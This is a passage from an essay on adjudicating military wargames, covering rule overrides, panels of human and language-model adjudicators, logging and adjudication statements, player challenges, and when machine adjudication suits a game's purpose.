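The paper also isn't entirely consistent about what overrides are for. It says staff must never use them to influence results, but lets the experiment director revive an enemy unit that died in a realistic fight if the friendly side still needs an opponent. That resembles the refloating of the fleet in Millennium Challenge. Yanoschik's safeguard is to log the change so analysts can allow for it. If staff revive four of ten destroyed friendly tanks without logging it, and the enemy destroys those four again, the simulation may report 14 kills.

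### Several adjudicators

Several adjudicators can rule on the same move and show players where their rulings differ. If three adjudicators each make a mistake 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. But if all three use the same wrong figure for a missile, the majority will be wrong as often as any one of them.

Language models may well share mistakes. Epstein describes a question from a separate medical benchmark on which eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer. An AI auditor then accepted that answer even though the primary source contradicted it. In the wargame experiment, removing any one of the panel's four models changed only 3.8 per cent of outcomes on average, so no single model controlled the result. But this doesn't make the four models independent. For example, the same company or network served all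 four, so a fault there could have affected every one.

Combining different methods may protect a game from errors better than adding more models. An umpire, a table based on trials and a language model are less likely to make the same mistake than three language models are. However, this combination takes up an umpire's scarce time, and someone has to maintain the table.

Showing the disagreement also has a drawback. If one of four adjudicators says the destroyer survived, Blue will quote that one, so the director should announce before the game how the panel will combine its views, for example by taking the median of the odds. Players also shouldn't treat agreement as a guarantee that a ruling follows the rules, because in Epstein's experiment the spread of the panel's odds did not predict which rulings would depart from them.

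### Logs and published statements

In 2017, a working group of 17 wargamers considered how someone would design a game to deceive a decision maker. Their list of methods, in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), includes using "black box simulations during adjudication" and arranging the data so that nobody can audit it. The group recommended an outside archive that records every change, independent monitors during the game, and a review board with the power to reject assumptions. The list draws on professional judgement and doesn't show how often anyone has used these methods.

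A good log lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct what happened. Epstein set a demanding standard by first checking that the logs alone could reproduce every player's resources on every turn of all nine games. Few wargames with human players could meet that standard, but a log can at least record the original ruling, the figures behind it, any change, and who made the change. In Millennium Challenge, such a record would have distinguished combat results from the numbers that staff had "aligned".

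The log should also include failed objections. Moorhouse says that when players dismiss a Red move with "that would never happen", the remark can be among a game's most valuable results, but it is lost unless somebody records it. The objection may expose a bad ruling or an assumption that Blue ought to question.

A log makes it possible to correct the report, but Blue will still have played three days without its destroyer. A log is also useless if nobody reads it, and Downes-Martin and colleagues observe that stakeholders rarely read even the full report of a game, preferring the quick briefing given straight afterwards. They expect organisers to resist some of their proposals as slow and expensive, and reply that the cost should depend on how much the game matters to national security.

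Epstein's proposed "adjudication statement" is short enough to go in that briefing. It was designed for AI evaluations as well as reports and investigations, and has eight items:

- the method, including how far the judge may depart from the rules and whether it may decline to rule
- the exact model and its settings
- the instructions it received
- how often different judges agree
- how much of the final result the judge controls
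- any check by humans
- how many rulings each conclusion rests on
- how often the same judge reverses itself

Most of this comes from records the organisers should already have, though the last item requires running the judge twice. To limit how much the judge controls, Epstein suggests using fixed rules for anything software can check mechanically. In a wargame, that might include fuel, ammunition and range. If the judge then controls 15 per cent of a score, replacing the judge can move the score by at most 15 per cent, which could still change the winner of a close game.

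Epstein also completed the statement for the experiment and had to report that nobody had recorded the exact model versions or randomness settings, and that no human had checked the rulings. This disclosure is useful to readers, but it doesn't improve the rulings.

For wargames, the statement should also give the source of the figures. The Halsey Alfa programme's combat tables draw on trials, exercises and intelligence, but also on a book compiled from its own earlier student games. If a ruling from one game enters the tables for the next, later games may seem to confirm it when they are only repeating it.

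### When challenges distort the game

Frequent challenges would slow a large game down. If players in a game like Global 14B disputed 5 per cent of the 214 items after a move, and each dispute took three minutes, the disputes would take up about half an hour of a two-hour adjudication period. A designer could borrow baseball's limit of two failed challenges per side, so that players would save their challenges for rulings that matter. Challenges also need a deadline, because reversing a turn-two ruling on turn five could mean replaying everything in between.

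Senior players can turn challenges to rulings into bargaining. Downes-Martin and colleagues advise organisers not to let the sponsor adjudicate or play for Blue, and not to let senior leaders redirect a game in progress. But they also want the sponsor to approve the written rules, so a determined sponsor could still influence the results before play begins.

Challenges can bias a game even if every one of them is justified. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes, ten against Blue and ten against Red. Blue's team, which includes an admiral, gets eight of the mistakes against it corrected, while Red's team of junior officers gets only two corrected. All ten corrections are accurate, but they leave two mistakes against Blue and eight against Red, so the game now favors Blue.

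Anonymous written challenges would help reduce the admiral's advantage. Umpires could also check a random sample of undisputed rulings, since players have little reason to report mistakes in their own favour.

### Where machine adjudication belongs

Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND, an American research organisation, would use AI mainly where people can cross-check its results. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, they judge the risk by whether researchers already understand the topic and whether the game uses an established method. They argue that AI is relatively safe on a familiar topic, riskier on a poorly understood one, and most dangerous when the game method is new as well. They are discussing AI in wargames generally, but their argument applies directly to rulings.

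The description of AI as being in its "glue on pizza" stage is out of date. The argument about cross-checking holds up better, since a more capable model still doesn't supply an independent answer to compare its rulings with. That argument favours machine adjudication in analytical games about well-studied kinds of combat, and counts against it in games that explore something new. Human umpires can't check their rulings on a new kind of war either, but they can argue about them in front of the players. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA recommends debate-style games for exploratory topics partly because nobody knows what figures a model would need.

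Others, including Moorhouse, would let the machine draft rulings on almost any topic, provided a person decides. Ellison and Shepherd likewise limit AI to a supporting role in games meant to assess or improve human decision-making. This arrangement suits training particularly well, because an instructor may want to change a result to teach a lesson and can explain the change in the debriefing. A wrong ruling in a training game may also do less immediate harm than one in a procurement study, though officers can still learn a false lesson about missiles from it.

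The case for making a machine the main adjudicator is strongest when a game needs detailed combat results. Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told the 2022 forum that the laboratory matches the depth of adjudication to a game's purpose. Games meant to discover problems or explore new ideas need only plausible outcomes. Research games, which might compare two versions of a weapon, need accurate performance figures for each. Games that test a plan and end in a recommendation need very detailed rulings, and the laboratory rarely runs them. When it needs firm numbers to answer a question, the laboratory normally gives the work to specialists in simulation or experiments.

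Charles Starkey of the company Group W described a wargame built on STORM, a simulation of whole military campaigns, that could work out 30 days of ground combat between ten brigades on each side within seconds, a speed no panel of umpires could match. But its results are hard to challenge during play. STORM calculates ground losses with coefficients that analysts derive from a more detailed model of a notional 48-hour battle, so a player who doubts a loss would have to question the coefficients and the detailed model as well as the result. In such a game, most of the checking has to happen before play, when experts can examine the data, or afterwards, when analysts can rerun the model with different figures.

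Sepinsky doubts that greater detail makes a game's story much more accurate. He argues that players may decide differently in a real war, and that this matters more than the precision of the combat results. If he is right, a detailed model is useful mainly for questions about the equipment itself.

Even then, a comparison can depend on a disputed figure. In the earlier example of a 40-missile salvo, raising the number of missiles each ship stops from seven to eight saves two ships if the missiles are 80 per cent reliable. At 70 per cent reliability it saves none, because no missile gets through in either case. An analyst who ran only one version could recommend buying the better defence or rejecting it, depending on a reliability figure players never saw.

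Many games have more than one purpose, which makes it harder to choose an adjudicator. An instructor at a staff college may spare Blue's destroyer so that the students can practise a rescue, while an analyst wants to use the same game to study losses. The instructor's ruling is right for the class, but the analyst cannot use it and needs the model's original ruling.
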